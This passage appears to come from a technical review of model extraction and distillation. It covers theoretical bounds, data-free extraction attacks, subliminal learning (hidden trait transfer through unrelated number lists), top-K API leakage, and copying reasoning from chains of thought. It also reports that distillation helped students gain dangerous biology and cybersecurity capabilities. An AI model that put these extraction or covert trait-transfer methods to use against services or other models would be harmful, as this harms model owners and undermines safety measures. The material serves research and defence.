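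Complexity rose and fidelity fell every time, as the score predicts. Accuracy also fell every time, so it predicts the same drop in fidelity, and both measures rank the three adversarially trained victims correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the theoretical score is a better predictor than accuracy. As a defence, adversarial training lowered fidelity by only 3 to 7 points but lowered the victims' accuracy by 10 to 15.

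### How far the score is from the theory

The extraction bound needs a positive definite kernel matrix, which is one whose eigenvalues are all above zero. Very wide networks guarantee this if no two inputs are multiples of each other, but the tested networks' matrices often weren't positive definite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that even after the repair mentioned earlier, which raises small eigenvalues to a threshold, only three of the 16 matrices (18.75%) were positive definite at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 87.5% at 0.5 and 93.75% at 5. In exact arithmetic, the repair would make every matrix positive definite, so the remaining failures suggest numerical errors.

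How well the score predicts fidelity also depends on the threshold. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the correlation between complexity and fidelity was −0.78 at a threshold of 0.05, −0.94 at 0.5 and −0.32 at 5, where −1 would be perfect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose 0.5 after comparing results on these same victims. They also calculated the kernel after training instead of at the start, and used probabilities instead of raw outputs. The score's success is therefore weak evidence for the bound that inspired it, though the score may well be a good empirical measure.

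### Formulas fitted to experiments

Instead of proving a limit, researchers can train many students and fit a formula to the results. Busbridge and colleagues did this for language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on real text, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 10%. Their formula for the student's loss is

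L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used for distillation. L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached by training on text without a teacher, and a separate formula predicts it. The other symbols are nine positive constants, which Busbridge and colleagues fitted to 697 training runs.

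Everything after the first L_T is the student's shortfall. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more data. The factor L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The square bracket depends on the teacher's ability relative to the student's, and reduces the shortfall when the teacher isn't much stronger. Together, these terms reproduce the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse.

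The formula's relative error was about 1% or less, including when Busbridge and colleagues fitted it to weaker students and used it to predict stronger ones. At a loss of 2.3, a 1% error is 0.023, which is equivalent to an error of about 2% in the typical probability of the next token. Because the shortfall is always positive, the student's predicted loss is never lower than the teacher's, but some students in the experiments did achieve a lower loss than their teachers.

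The formula predicts a student's performance on text, not its fidelity to the teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that as the width of a student trained on Shakespeare's text rose from 10% to 100% of its full size, its agreement with the teacher's mistakes grew much faster than its agreement with the teacher's correct answers. We can't tell from a lower loss which kind of agreement has increased.

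Fitted formulas can also disagree about what matters. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found that a teacher's score isn't enough. In their method, the student writes its own answers to mathematics problems and the teacher grades each token. Using 25 pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus a few teachers that were themselves products of distillation, they fitted

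1 − G = 0.97 · N_S^(−0.30) · N_T^(0.27) · (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

where G is the student's best accuracy, G_T is the teacher's accuracy, and N_S and N_T are their sizes in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the student's size and the accuracy of a teacher of that size. For a 7-billion-parameter student and a teacher that scores 70%, it predicts about 81% if the teacher has 1.5 billion parameters and 71% if it has 7 billion.

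When Bao and colleagues left out the largest student or teacher and predicted its results, the typical error was 0.55 or 0.68 percentage points, respectively. When they left out each size in turn, the error was 1.66 points, compared with 2.55 for a formula that used only the teacher's score. The two studies differ in training method, task and measure of success, so both findings may be right in their own settings, but neither formula is safe to use in the other's.

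Researchers have fitted at least one formula to extraction itself. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies an attack that recovers random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, from counterfactual explanations. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the number of queries needed for an exact copy grew in proportion to the number of nodes raised to the power 0.38. At that rate, a forest with ten times as many nodes needs about 2.4 times as many queries.

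A model's owner can estimate how well a copy is likely to do by attacking the model with small query budgets, fitting a formula to the results and extrapolating. An upper bound on disagreement can't provide this estimate, even when it isn't vacuous. But the fitted estimate has no guarantee, and an attacker who uses another method may do much better. A bound needs no trial attacks and covers every distribution and victim that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. When a bound doesn't apply, the owner can find out which assumption doesn't hold.

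### Why published attacks are hard to compare

Fitting a formula to published attacks instead of running new ones would require comparable results. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers in their review by what the attacker knows, with two options for the copy's architecture, four for the attacker's data and three for the victim's answers. They argue that comparisons are fair only between papers with the same combination of options. Of the 24 possible combinations, the largest group contains at most 11 papers, and a quarter have none.

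Papers within a group may still leave out important details. Of the 47 papers, 29 don't report whether the copy started from pretrained weights. In the image-classifier attack described earlier, that choice changed the copy's accuracy by 58 points, far more than most differences between attacks. Some papers also omit the query budget, and others give the maximum number of queries allowed instead of the number the attack needed.

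Success is also hard to compare. No measure appears in all 47 papers. The most common is the copy's accuracy, but it means little without the victim's accuracy, and many papers leave out fidelity. Some test whether inputs altered to fool the copy also fool the victim, but the permitted size of the alteration ranges from 0.01 to 0.9 across 12 papers, and larger alterations succeed more easily. The tasks are also narrow, as 45 of the papers use CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

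Even a well-reported fidelity score may not be enough to tell whether two models behave alike. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) points out that equally accurate models can differ in fairness and interpretability, so it evaluates stolen models on fidelity, fairness, and how much equally good models vary.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, declines to rank extraction methods across papers. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. It also recommends that researchers state what they count as a query, because a service may run its model many times to produce one explanation. Such curves would test the bounds better, because the bounds predict how disagreement falls as queries increase, and a single score at the end of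 an attack can't show that.

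## What happens when the queries differ from the inputs that matter

A curve of fidelity against the number of queries, like a generalisation bound, holds only for the kind of input used to measure it. An attacker who wants to copy a classifier of medical scans may have no scans and have to query it with ordinary photographs. Let Q be the distribution of the attacker's queries and P the distribution of the inputs that matter, such as those customers send. Testing the copy on queries held back from training doesn't measure how much it disagrees with the original on P, because those queries also come from Q.

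### Extending a bound from Q to P

One extension uses the density ratio, which is how many times more common an input is under P than under Q. Let A be the set of inputs on which copy and victim disagree, and let R be the largest density ratio of any input. Every input in A is at most R times as common under P as under Q, so

P(A) ≤ R · Q(A)

If the models disagree on 2% of queries and R is 5, they disagree on at most 10% of target inputs, and they reach 10% only if every disagreement falls on an input with a ratio of 5. The attacker can make up for the shift with more queries. For the class of 2^10,000 functions used earlier, guaranteeing at most 10% disagreement on target inputs takes about 69,000 queries drawn from P, or about 347,000 drawn from Q.

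With 2% disagreement on queries, the bound is vacuous once R reaches 50, and R can be far larger. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent and each could be 1% more likely under P than under Q, the largest ratio would be 1.01^3,072, about 19 trillion.

If P includes inputs that the attacker never sends, R is infinite. Part of the bound survives if we set those inputs aside. Suppose they make up a share β of P, and let R cover only the rest. Then

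P(A) ≤ R · Q(A) + β

With β = 3%, the limit in the example rises from 10% to 13%. With β = 40%, no number of queries can bring the limit below 40%. A tighter guarantee would need further assumptions, because the copy could be wrong on every input that the queries missed.

The Wasserstein distance W, introduced earlier, gives a finite limit even when P and Q don't overlap, provided that the models' outputs change gradually. Let g(x) be a loss that measures how far apart the two models' outputs are on input x. Suppose that moving the input by a distance s changes g by at most Λs, where Λ is known as a Lipschitz constant. Now pair target inputs with query inputs so that the average distance within pairs is W, the smallest possible. In each pair, the loss on the target input exceeds the loss on the query by at most Λ times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs gives

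E_P[g] ≤ E_Q[g] + ΛW

Cheng and colleagues' theorem on synthetic queries is a bound of this type. For example, if the queries are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target inputs are uniform between 2 and 3, R is infinite but W is only 2. If the average loss on queries and Λ are both 0.02, the average loss on target inputs is at most 0.06. If Λ is 0.5, the extra term WΛ is 1, so the bound is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1.

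Let g be the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any class. We can't use disagreement itself as g, because the top answer changes abruptly at a decision boundary. Where the victim's top class leads by at least 0.5, the copy can give a different top answer only if g is at least 0.25. If g averages 0.06, it can be that large on at most 24% of inputs. The models therefore disagree on at most 24% of inputs plus the share on which the victim's lead is below 0.5.

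Neural networks can also have very large Lipschitz constants, since a tiny change to an image can alter a classifier's answer. If moving an image by a distance of 0.01 can raise g from 0 to 1, then Λ is at least 100, and the bound is vacuous for any W of 0.01 or more. Querying can't rule out a large Λ, because a finite set of answers gives only a lower bound on it.

How much an attacker can learn from queries outside the target region depends on the victim. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* gives an example in which the victim separates two classes with the line y = αx. The inputs have x between 0 and 100, but only those with x between 20 and 80 matter. An attacker who knows that the boundary is a single line of this form can find it with two samples from anywhere. If the owner adds a different line in each of the outer regions, the boundary has five unknown numbers instead of one, and an attacker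 who doesn't know which region matters needs at least six samples. P and Q can stay the same, and the victim still gives the same answers on every input that matters, but its answers in the outer regions no longer reveal the boundary in the middle.

### Attacks without the victim's data

Attackers often do better than these bounds can guarantee. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) queried image classifiers with random images from a different distribution than the classifiers' training data. The copies performed well, even when their architecture differed from the original's. The paper reports that an attacker could make a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

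Starting from pretrained networks probably helped these copies. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attack queries the victim with part of ImageNet and builds the copy from a publicly available pretrained network. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, reports that the attack worked when the copy's architecture differed from the victim's, provided both used pretrained networks. If so, the copy had already learned much of what the victim had learned about images before the first query.

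In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used several sets of images as queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy was 95.5%. With images from CIFAR-100, the copy reached 93.5%. With SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it reached at most 66.6%, and with MNIST's handwritten digits at most 37.2%. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of CIFAR-10 but aren't among the classes of CIFAR-100, so the density ratio for those pictures must be enormous. Yet the copy made with CIFAR-100 lost only two points of accuracy, which Truong and colleagues largely attribute to both datasets coming from the same larger collection.

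A copy of a victim trained on house numbers reached over 84% accuracy using only random noise as queries, even though noise looks nothing like a house number. That is higher than the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy made using house numbers as queries. Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is a simpler task, which the copy can learn from almost any input.

"Data-Free Model Extraction" describes an attack that needs no real images. A generator network turns random noise into pictures. The copy is trained to reduce its disagreement with the victim on these pictures, while the generator is trained to increase it. Training the generator requires knowing how the victim's outputs change with the picture, which the attacker estimates by querying the victim with slightly altered versions. The copy reached 99% of the victim's accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with 2 million queries,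 and 92% of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million.

This method would make a shift term unnecessary if the generator always found the inputs with the greatest disagreement, because low disagreement on those inputs would imply low disagreement under every P. But nothing guarantees that a trained generator finds them.

The method is also expensive. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* estimates that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400, so 20 million queries save money only if each costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who has 3,000 images from the victim's own distribution breaks even at $0.80 per query. *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) matched the accuracy of earlier attacks with up to 75.7% fewer queries by using several generators and filtering their images for harder ones and a more even spread across classes.

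Researchers don't agree on which of these attacks involve a large shift. Oliynyk and colleagues classify the queries in *Knockoff Nets* and in Marich, Karmakar and Basu's 2023 attack, as unrelated to the victim's task, but *Beyond Labeling Oracles* lists both among attacks whose queries come from the victim's distribution or a similar one. The shift may also be getting smaller in practice. Cheng and colleagues argue that because large models now train on broad public data, attackers may have similarly broad data.

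### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described a more extreme case they called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They train a second copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists and then ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

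Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on number lists from an ordinary teacher. The number lists contain no questions about animals, so the density ratio is infinite. The Wasserstein bound doesn't help either, because it would need a distance measure that puts number lists close to questions about animals.

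Cloud's group also designed a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, which Li and colleagues repeated. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, and its extra outputs change only because they share the network's earlier layers. The student then learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. A student that started from the teacher's initial parameters recognised 75.16% of real digits, while one that started from different parameters recognised 9.52%, about chance.

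In both experiments, queries closer to the target inputs worked less well. The digit student learned more from noise than from real images of digits. With the cat-loving teacher, cats appeared in 90.8% of the student's answers after training on random-number prompts, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to varied, unstructured inputs activating more of the network.

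### The one-step theorem

Cloud's group proved a theorem about students that start from the same parameters as their teacher. Let D be the change in the teacher's parameters during its training, and let J be the matrix of the queried outputs' gradients at the shared start. If D is small, the straight-line approximation applies, and the teacher's outputs on the queries differ from the student's by JD. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, moves the student's parameters by

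step = η · JᵀJD

The dot product of this with D is η‖JD‖², which can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the queries are. If the teacher's change was a single gradient step on its training loss, D points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. A small enough step by the student then lowers the loss too, unless JD is zero, which would mean that the teacher's change had no effect on the queried outputs.

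The theorem doesn't guarantee progress on every output. Suppose training changed the teacher's parameters by D = (3, 4), and the queried output depends only on the first parameter, so the student's step is (3η, 0). Training lowered another output, equal to the first parameter minus the second, by 1 in the teacher, but the student's step raises it by 3η.

If the student starts from different parameters, the gap between the two models' outputs also includes the difference between two unrelated networks. The student's step then mostly corrects that difference, and the proof no longer works.

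Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, point out that the theorem does not cover later steps, which start from other parameters. In their experiments with extra outputs, the student improved as the teacher moved further from their shared starting parameters, but got worse once the teacher had moved too far.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed the digit experiment through full training in 100 runs. On about 78% of steps, the update that matched the extra outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The students' average accuracy was 55.28%. Removing the helpful part of each update lowered this to 10.14%, although the students' loss on the noise images followed practically the same curve.

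The two groups of students had the same architecture, the same kinds of query and target input, and almost the same loss on the queries. A bound calculated from those facts alone must be the same for both groups, so it must allow an error of about 90%. That bound would be correct, but it couldn't explain why one group did so much better. The digit experiment differs from ordinary extraction because the student matches outputs other than the ones that matter. In the number-list experiments, only the inputs differ from the ones that matter.

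### Where the effect vanished or weakened

Subliminal learning is often fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which adjusts a model through small added matrices. The rank of these matrices sets how many independent changes they can make. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation. At rank 32, a student whose teacher loved wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when it was empty. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers.

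*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect in three language models when all the parameters were trained, or when the optimiser was plain gradient descent. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a smaller model with both conditions at once, so neither condition always prevents it.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the teacher and student need a shared start. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they do, because the teacher acts like a random network when it turns a preference into numbers, and only a student with the same random structure can reverse the process. This would explain why shuffling the numbers removed the effect in earlier experiments. Tang and colleagues tested a similar change, replacing each number with a random draw that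 preserved only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, a family of small open models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family.

Tang and colleagues also varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Among those students, they measured the gain over the matching control:

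| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Their median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same start, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different start and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Each of these shares is well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared start, but is much stronger with one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar difference in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers and a Llama student in a few per cent. The type of data matters too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes traits that reached unrelated models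 through pairs of better and worse answers selected to favour the trait.

### A shift term that depends on both models

The linear student described earlier shows what the two bounds leave out. The victim's weights are (3, 4), and a copy that starts from zero and queries only the input (1, 0) learns (3, 0). On the input (5, 0), at a distance of 4 from the query, the copy matches the victim exactly. On (1, 0.1), only 0.1 away, the victim returns 3.4 and the copy returns 3. The copy's error depends on whether the target input is a linear combination of the queried inputs, and an input can be close to a query without being one.

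Let G_out be the part of the gap between the victim's weights and the copy's starting weights that lies outside the span of the queries. As noted earlier, training never changes that part, so the error on a target input x is

error(x) = |x · G_out|

A good starting point can make up for missing queries. On the input (0, 1), the copy that started from zero is wrong by 4. If it had started from (0, 3.9), the same query would have left it wrong by only 0.1. For networks whose parameters stay close together, the same formula holds approximately, with the gradient of the output in place of x. Starting closer to the original may therefore explain why pretrained copies cope with unrelated queries and why subliminal learning is strongest between models with the same starting parameters.

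Zhang and Chen trained networks on images of digits and clothing, then retrained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They started the student from the network as it was before this retraining, and trained it to match only the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. They calculated what share of the parameter change relevant to the confusion could be recovered from those outputs. For convolutional networks the share was about zero, and the student didn't pick up the confusion. For a small, fully connected network the share was 0.11, and the student's rate of confusion was 41% of the teacher's. For a simulated quantum network the figures were 0.73 and 95%. Students picked up more of the confusion in designs with a higher share, though Zhang and Chen tested only a few small designs.

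Attackers can sometimes start from the same model as their target, because companies often build services by fine-tuning public models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model, the teacher, to count letters and then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student that started from the same public model and trained on those answers improved its letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, transferred only when the student also saw the teacher's probabilities for its most likely words.

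Tang and colleagues' results suggest that even a good measure of the gap between two models would not be enough to predict how strongly a trait passes between them. Swapping teacher and student could greatly change the strength of the effect, although the gap between their original parameters stayed the same. Across versions of one model saved during its training, the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the versions were, explained 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out tests. A model's ability to pass on a trait is therefore partly separate from its ability to acquire one, and a theory of shift would need to account for both.

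The distillation view is still reasonable, because permitted distillers can face the same shift, and Truong and colleagues adapted their attack from a method for distilling without the teacher's training data. The error formula also comes from the same linear theory as supervision complexity. But a correction based only on P and Q is wrong for most real attacks, since it can be infinite even when the copy is nearly perfect. A better correction would use the two models' gradients and starting parameters. An attacker can't calculate it without the victim's parameters. An owner who fine-tuned a public model knows those parameters and sees every query, so they could estimate the correction by assuming that the attacker starts from the same public model.

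## Does matching a language model's outputs copy its abilities?

Most of the bounds described so far concern a victim that gives one short answer to each input, such as a class label. A language model answers a prompt with hundreds of tokens, each dependent on those before it. The student has usually learned from a large amount of text before it sees any of the victim's answers, so the relevant measure is how much ability those answers add. A service that sells access to a language model also typically hides most or all of the model's probabilities.

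### From tokens to whole answers

Treating every possible answer as a class makes the many-class version of the supervision-complexity bound useless, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of classes. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, which allows about 10^1,036 different answers of 200 tokens.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, lets us build up from single tokens instead. For the next token, it is the average of ln(p/q) over the tokens that the teacher might write, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the copy's. For a whole answer of T tokens, the divergences add up:

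KL(answer) = E[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T]

Here KLₜ compares the two models' probabilities at step t, and the average E runs over text that the teacher writes.

This sum limits how far the two models can differ in ability. The total variation distance between two models, defined earlier, bounds the difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of texts, including the set of all correct solutions to a problem. The copy's chance of solving the problem therefore differs from the teacher's by at most this distance, which is at most √(KL(answer)/2).

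So a close enough match does copy the teacher's ability, but the match must be very close to guarantee this. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token, it totals 2 over a 200-token answer, and the bound on the difference in ability is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. To guarantee a difference of at most 5 points, the divergence would have to average no more than 0.000025 per token.

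The copy must also match the teacher on the teacher's own solutions, because the formula averages over those. If it only matches how the teacher predicts the wording of the questions, the formula gives no guarantee.

### What a list of top scores leaves open

Some services return scores for only the K tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, where K is often 5 or 20. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, work out how much this leaves undetermined by asking how far apart two probability distributions can be when both are compatible with the scores shown.

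Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of five tokens, and a service returns its raw scores (logits) for only the top two. If raising e to the power of these scores gives weights of 8 and 2, each of the three hidden tokens has a weight between 0 and 2, since otherwise it would be in the top two. If all three hidden weights are practically 0, the shown tokens have probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.2. If all three are 2, the total weight is 16, so the shown tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, and each hidden token has a probability of 0.125. The total variation distance between these two distributions is about 0.375.

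No compatible pair is further apart. In general, let V be the size of the vocabulary, τ the lowest score shown and Z the sum of the shown tokens' weights. The V − K hidden tokens have a combined weight of at most (V − K)e^τ, so their share of the probability is at most

U_K = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

Suppose two compatible distributions give the hidden tokens total shares of t and s, where t is the larger. The shown tokens keep the same proportions in both, so the differences between their probabilities add up to t − s. The differences for the hidden tokens add up to at most t + s. The total variation distance is half the sum of these two totals, so it is at most t, which is at most U_K. The distribution that gives the hidden tokens no probability and the one that gives them the largest possible equal weights are exactly U_K apart.

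An attacker who knows the vocabulary size can calculate U_K from a single response. Nie and colleagues calculated it at 3,200 positions in text, using a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on mathematics. The mean was 0.908 at K = 20 and 0.809 at K = 100. These values are high because there are so many hidden tokens. At K = 20, the shown tokens must have a combined weight about 152,000 times that of the 20th token to bring U_K down to 0.5.

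An attacker can infer far more if the service returns probabilities normalised over the whole vocabulary than if it returns raw scores, although the raw scores lack only the number needed to normalise them. If the two shown tokens have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18, the hidden tokens must share the remaining 0.10. The attacker doesn't know how it is divided among them, so two compatible distributions can still differ by up to 0.10. For the mathematics model at K = 20, the hidden share averaged 0.176.

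Nie and colleagues also derive a minimum divergence that no attacker can be sure of beating from one raw response. In the five-token example, the attacker doesn't know which extreme is true. The safest guess between the two gives the hidden tokens a combined 14.6%, which leaves a divergence of 0.158 either way. At the average U_K for K = 20, the same calculation gives 0.538 per token.

Yet one of their students got below this floor. For K between 10 and 100, its divergence from the teacher on encyclopaedia text was about 0.36 to 0.40, while the floor ranged from 0.63 to 0.44. This is possible because the floor applies to the worst teacher compatible with the scores, and real teachers don't spread most of their probability over 150,000 implausible tokens. The student also started from the same original model as the teacher, and that model is a good guide to the teacher's hidden scores. If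 fine-tuning raised no hidden score by more than 1, the mean U_K would fall from 0.908 to 0.492. But Nie and colleagues found that their own teacher broke this assumption, and even a limit of 5 failed at 21% of positions.

The theorem also treats each position separately. Answers at different positions can constrain each other, as in the low-logit-rank algorithm described earlier, but that algorithm's guarantee requires a score for every token.

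### An experiment with school mathematics

Nie and colleagues tested what these limits mean for an attacker by teaching a model a new skill and then trying to copy that skill. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on 7,473 worked problems from GSM8K, which raised its score on 500 test problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. The trained model was the teacher, and every student started from the original model. The share of the teacher's new ability that a student regained is the student's gain divided by the teacher's gain of 40.6 points.

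They also measured how much of the distributional gap each student closed. Their yardstick was a student that had trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, without any teacher. If its divergence from the teacher on held-out articles is 1.037 and another student's is 0.010, the second has closed 99% of the gap. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| What the student learned from | Gap closed | Test score | Ability regained |
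|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, no teacher | 0% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top scores on articles, simple method | −14% | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Top scores on articles, method that also constrains hidden scores | 60.0% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| All scores on articles | 96.9% | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top scores on mathematics questions | 98.4% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| All scores on mathematics questions | 99.0% | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | – | 43.0% | 96.1% |

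The last row matters most to an owner because the attacker saw only finished text, without probability scores. Every language-model service has to provide that text, so hiding scores alone can't protect this skill. A student that learned from both solutions and scores regained 102.6%, which is indistinguishable from a full copy.

In the two rows for mathematics questions, both students were almost equally close to the teacher on Wikipedia articles, but one regained 45 points more of the teacher's ability. This doesn't conflict with the formula for whole answers, which depends on how closely a student matches the teacher while the teacher is solving a problem. Nobody measured that for these students. They were trained to match the teacher's predictions only within the text of the questions, and neither saw how the teacher continued from there.

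The 99% is also less impressive than it sounds. The baseline student had moved away from the common starting point by training on articles, so a student that had hardly changed from the original model might look close to the teacher by comparison, even if it had learned nothing.

The 11.8% regained from top scores is barely better than the 8.4% that a student regained with no teacher, and with only 500 test problems, its standard error is about three points. But the simple method regained 27.8% from top scores on articles, so a student can regain more than 11.8% from top scores. Nie and colleagues suggest that the simple method helps because it better preserves the teacher's most likely token. In a separate comparison at K = 20, the most likely token of a student trained this way matched the teacher's 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the method that constrains hidden scores.

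The researchers trained another teacher to write short programs, which raised its score from 2.0% to 29.0%. Students recovered 46.3% of this gain from top scores, 44.4% from all scores and 100.0% from written programs. All scores no longer had the large advantage over top scores seen in mathematics, but complete answers kept their advantage.

### How far one small model can take us

The experiment provides counterexamples to two general claims. The first is that a copy that closely matches a model on ordinary text must also have its abilities, and the second is that an attacker needs the model's probabilities to copy a skill. In both cases, the measured differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

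This experiment doesn't show how much ability attackers regain in general. The teacher and students each had 600 million parameters and started from the same point, and results on subliminal learning suggest that this is about the most favourable situation a copier could have. When Nie and colleagues used a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and a student with 600 million, the top-score methods no longer brought the student closer to the teacher than training without a teacher did. In that test they measured only closeness, not ability.

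Some of the skill may also be presentation. The test took the number after an agreed marker or, if there was none, the last number in the first 256 tokens. The original model could therefore have failed a problem by reasoning correctly but for too long. The test would then count learning when to stop and how to lay out an answer as mathematical ability, and 2,000 examples are plenty to learn a layout.

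### From imitating style to copying reasoning

Three years earlier, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about copying language models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the copies' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. On more targeted tests, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its factual accuracy. The paper concluded that developers would do better to build stronger base models than to imitate proprietary ones.

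Part of that conclusion now looks out of date. According to Nie and colleagues, work on DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 showed that reasoning ability transfers when a student trains on a teacher's chains of thought, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Students are also much stronger than in 2023, so they may need the teacher less for facts and more for ways of using what they already know. The warning about human raters still applies, because a copy can sound like its teacher without being as capable.

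The noisy parities described earlier show why seeing the working could make such a difference. No efficient algorithm seems able to find the secret positions from random strings and final answers alone. But if the teacher writes down each position as it counts, each step is easy to learn and a single answer reveals the whole set.

Two companies have compared training on full reasoning with training on the summaries that their services display. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Students scored 80.4% after training on the full reasoning and 71.8% after training on summaries, so the second group failed 44% more tasks than the first.

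How much protection this gives depends on the students' scores before training. If they started at 60%, summaries gave them 11.8 of the 20.4 points that full reasoning would have given, or 58%. If they started at 70%, summaries gave them only 17% of the gain from full reasoning. The scores may also be inflated. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports flawed tests and growing contamination, meaning that some of the material was in models' training data. Contamination would affect both groups of students, so it casts more doubt on the two scores than on which is higher.

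OpenAI ran a similar comparison for its *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), one group of student models learned from a teacher's exact reasoning and the other from summaries and final answers. Both groups started from the same base model, and the first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that the advantage held after a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

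Both companies have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning, so independent replications would be useful. Still, the results point in the same direction as the small mathematics experiment and Jiang's finding that removing the working was the only simple defence that badly hurt a student model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distilling a frontier model helped students reach dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. The 2023 copies, by contrast, had improved mainly on what their training data covered. If Anthropic's finding holds generally, an owner can't protect a sensitive subject just by having the model refuse to discuss it, because a student that reasons better will also do better on that subject.

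### What companies and governments report

Distillation of language models began as a research technique and is now the subject of a dispute between governments. Most of the public evidence consists of counts from the companies whose models were targeted.

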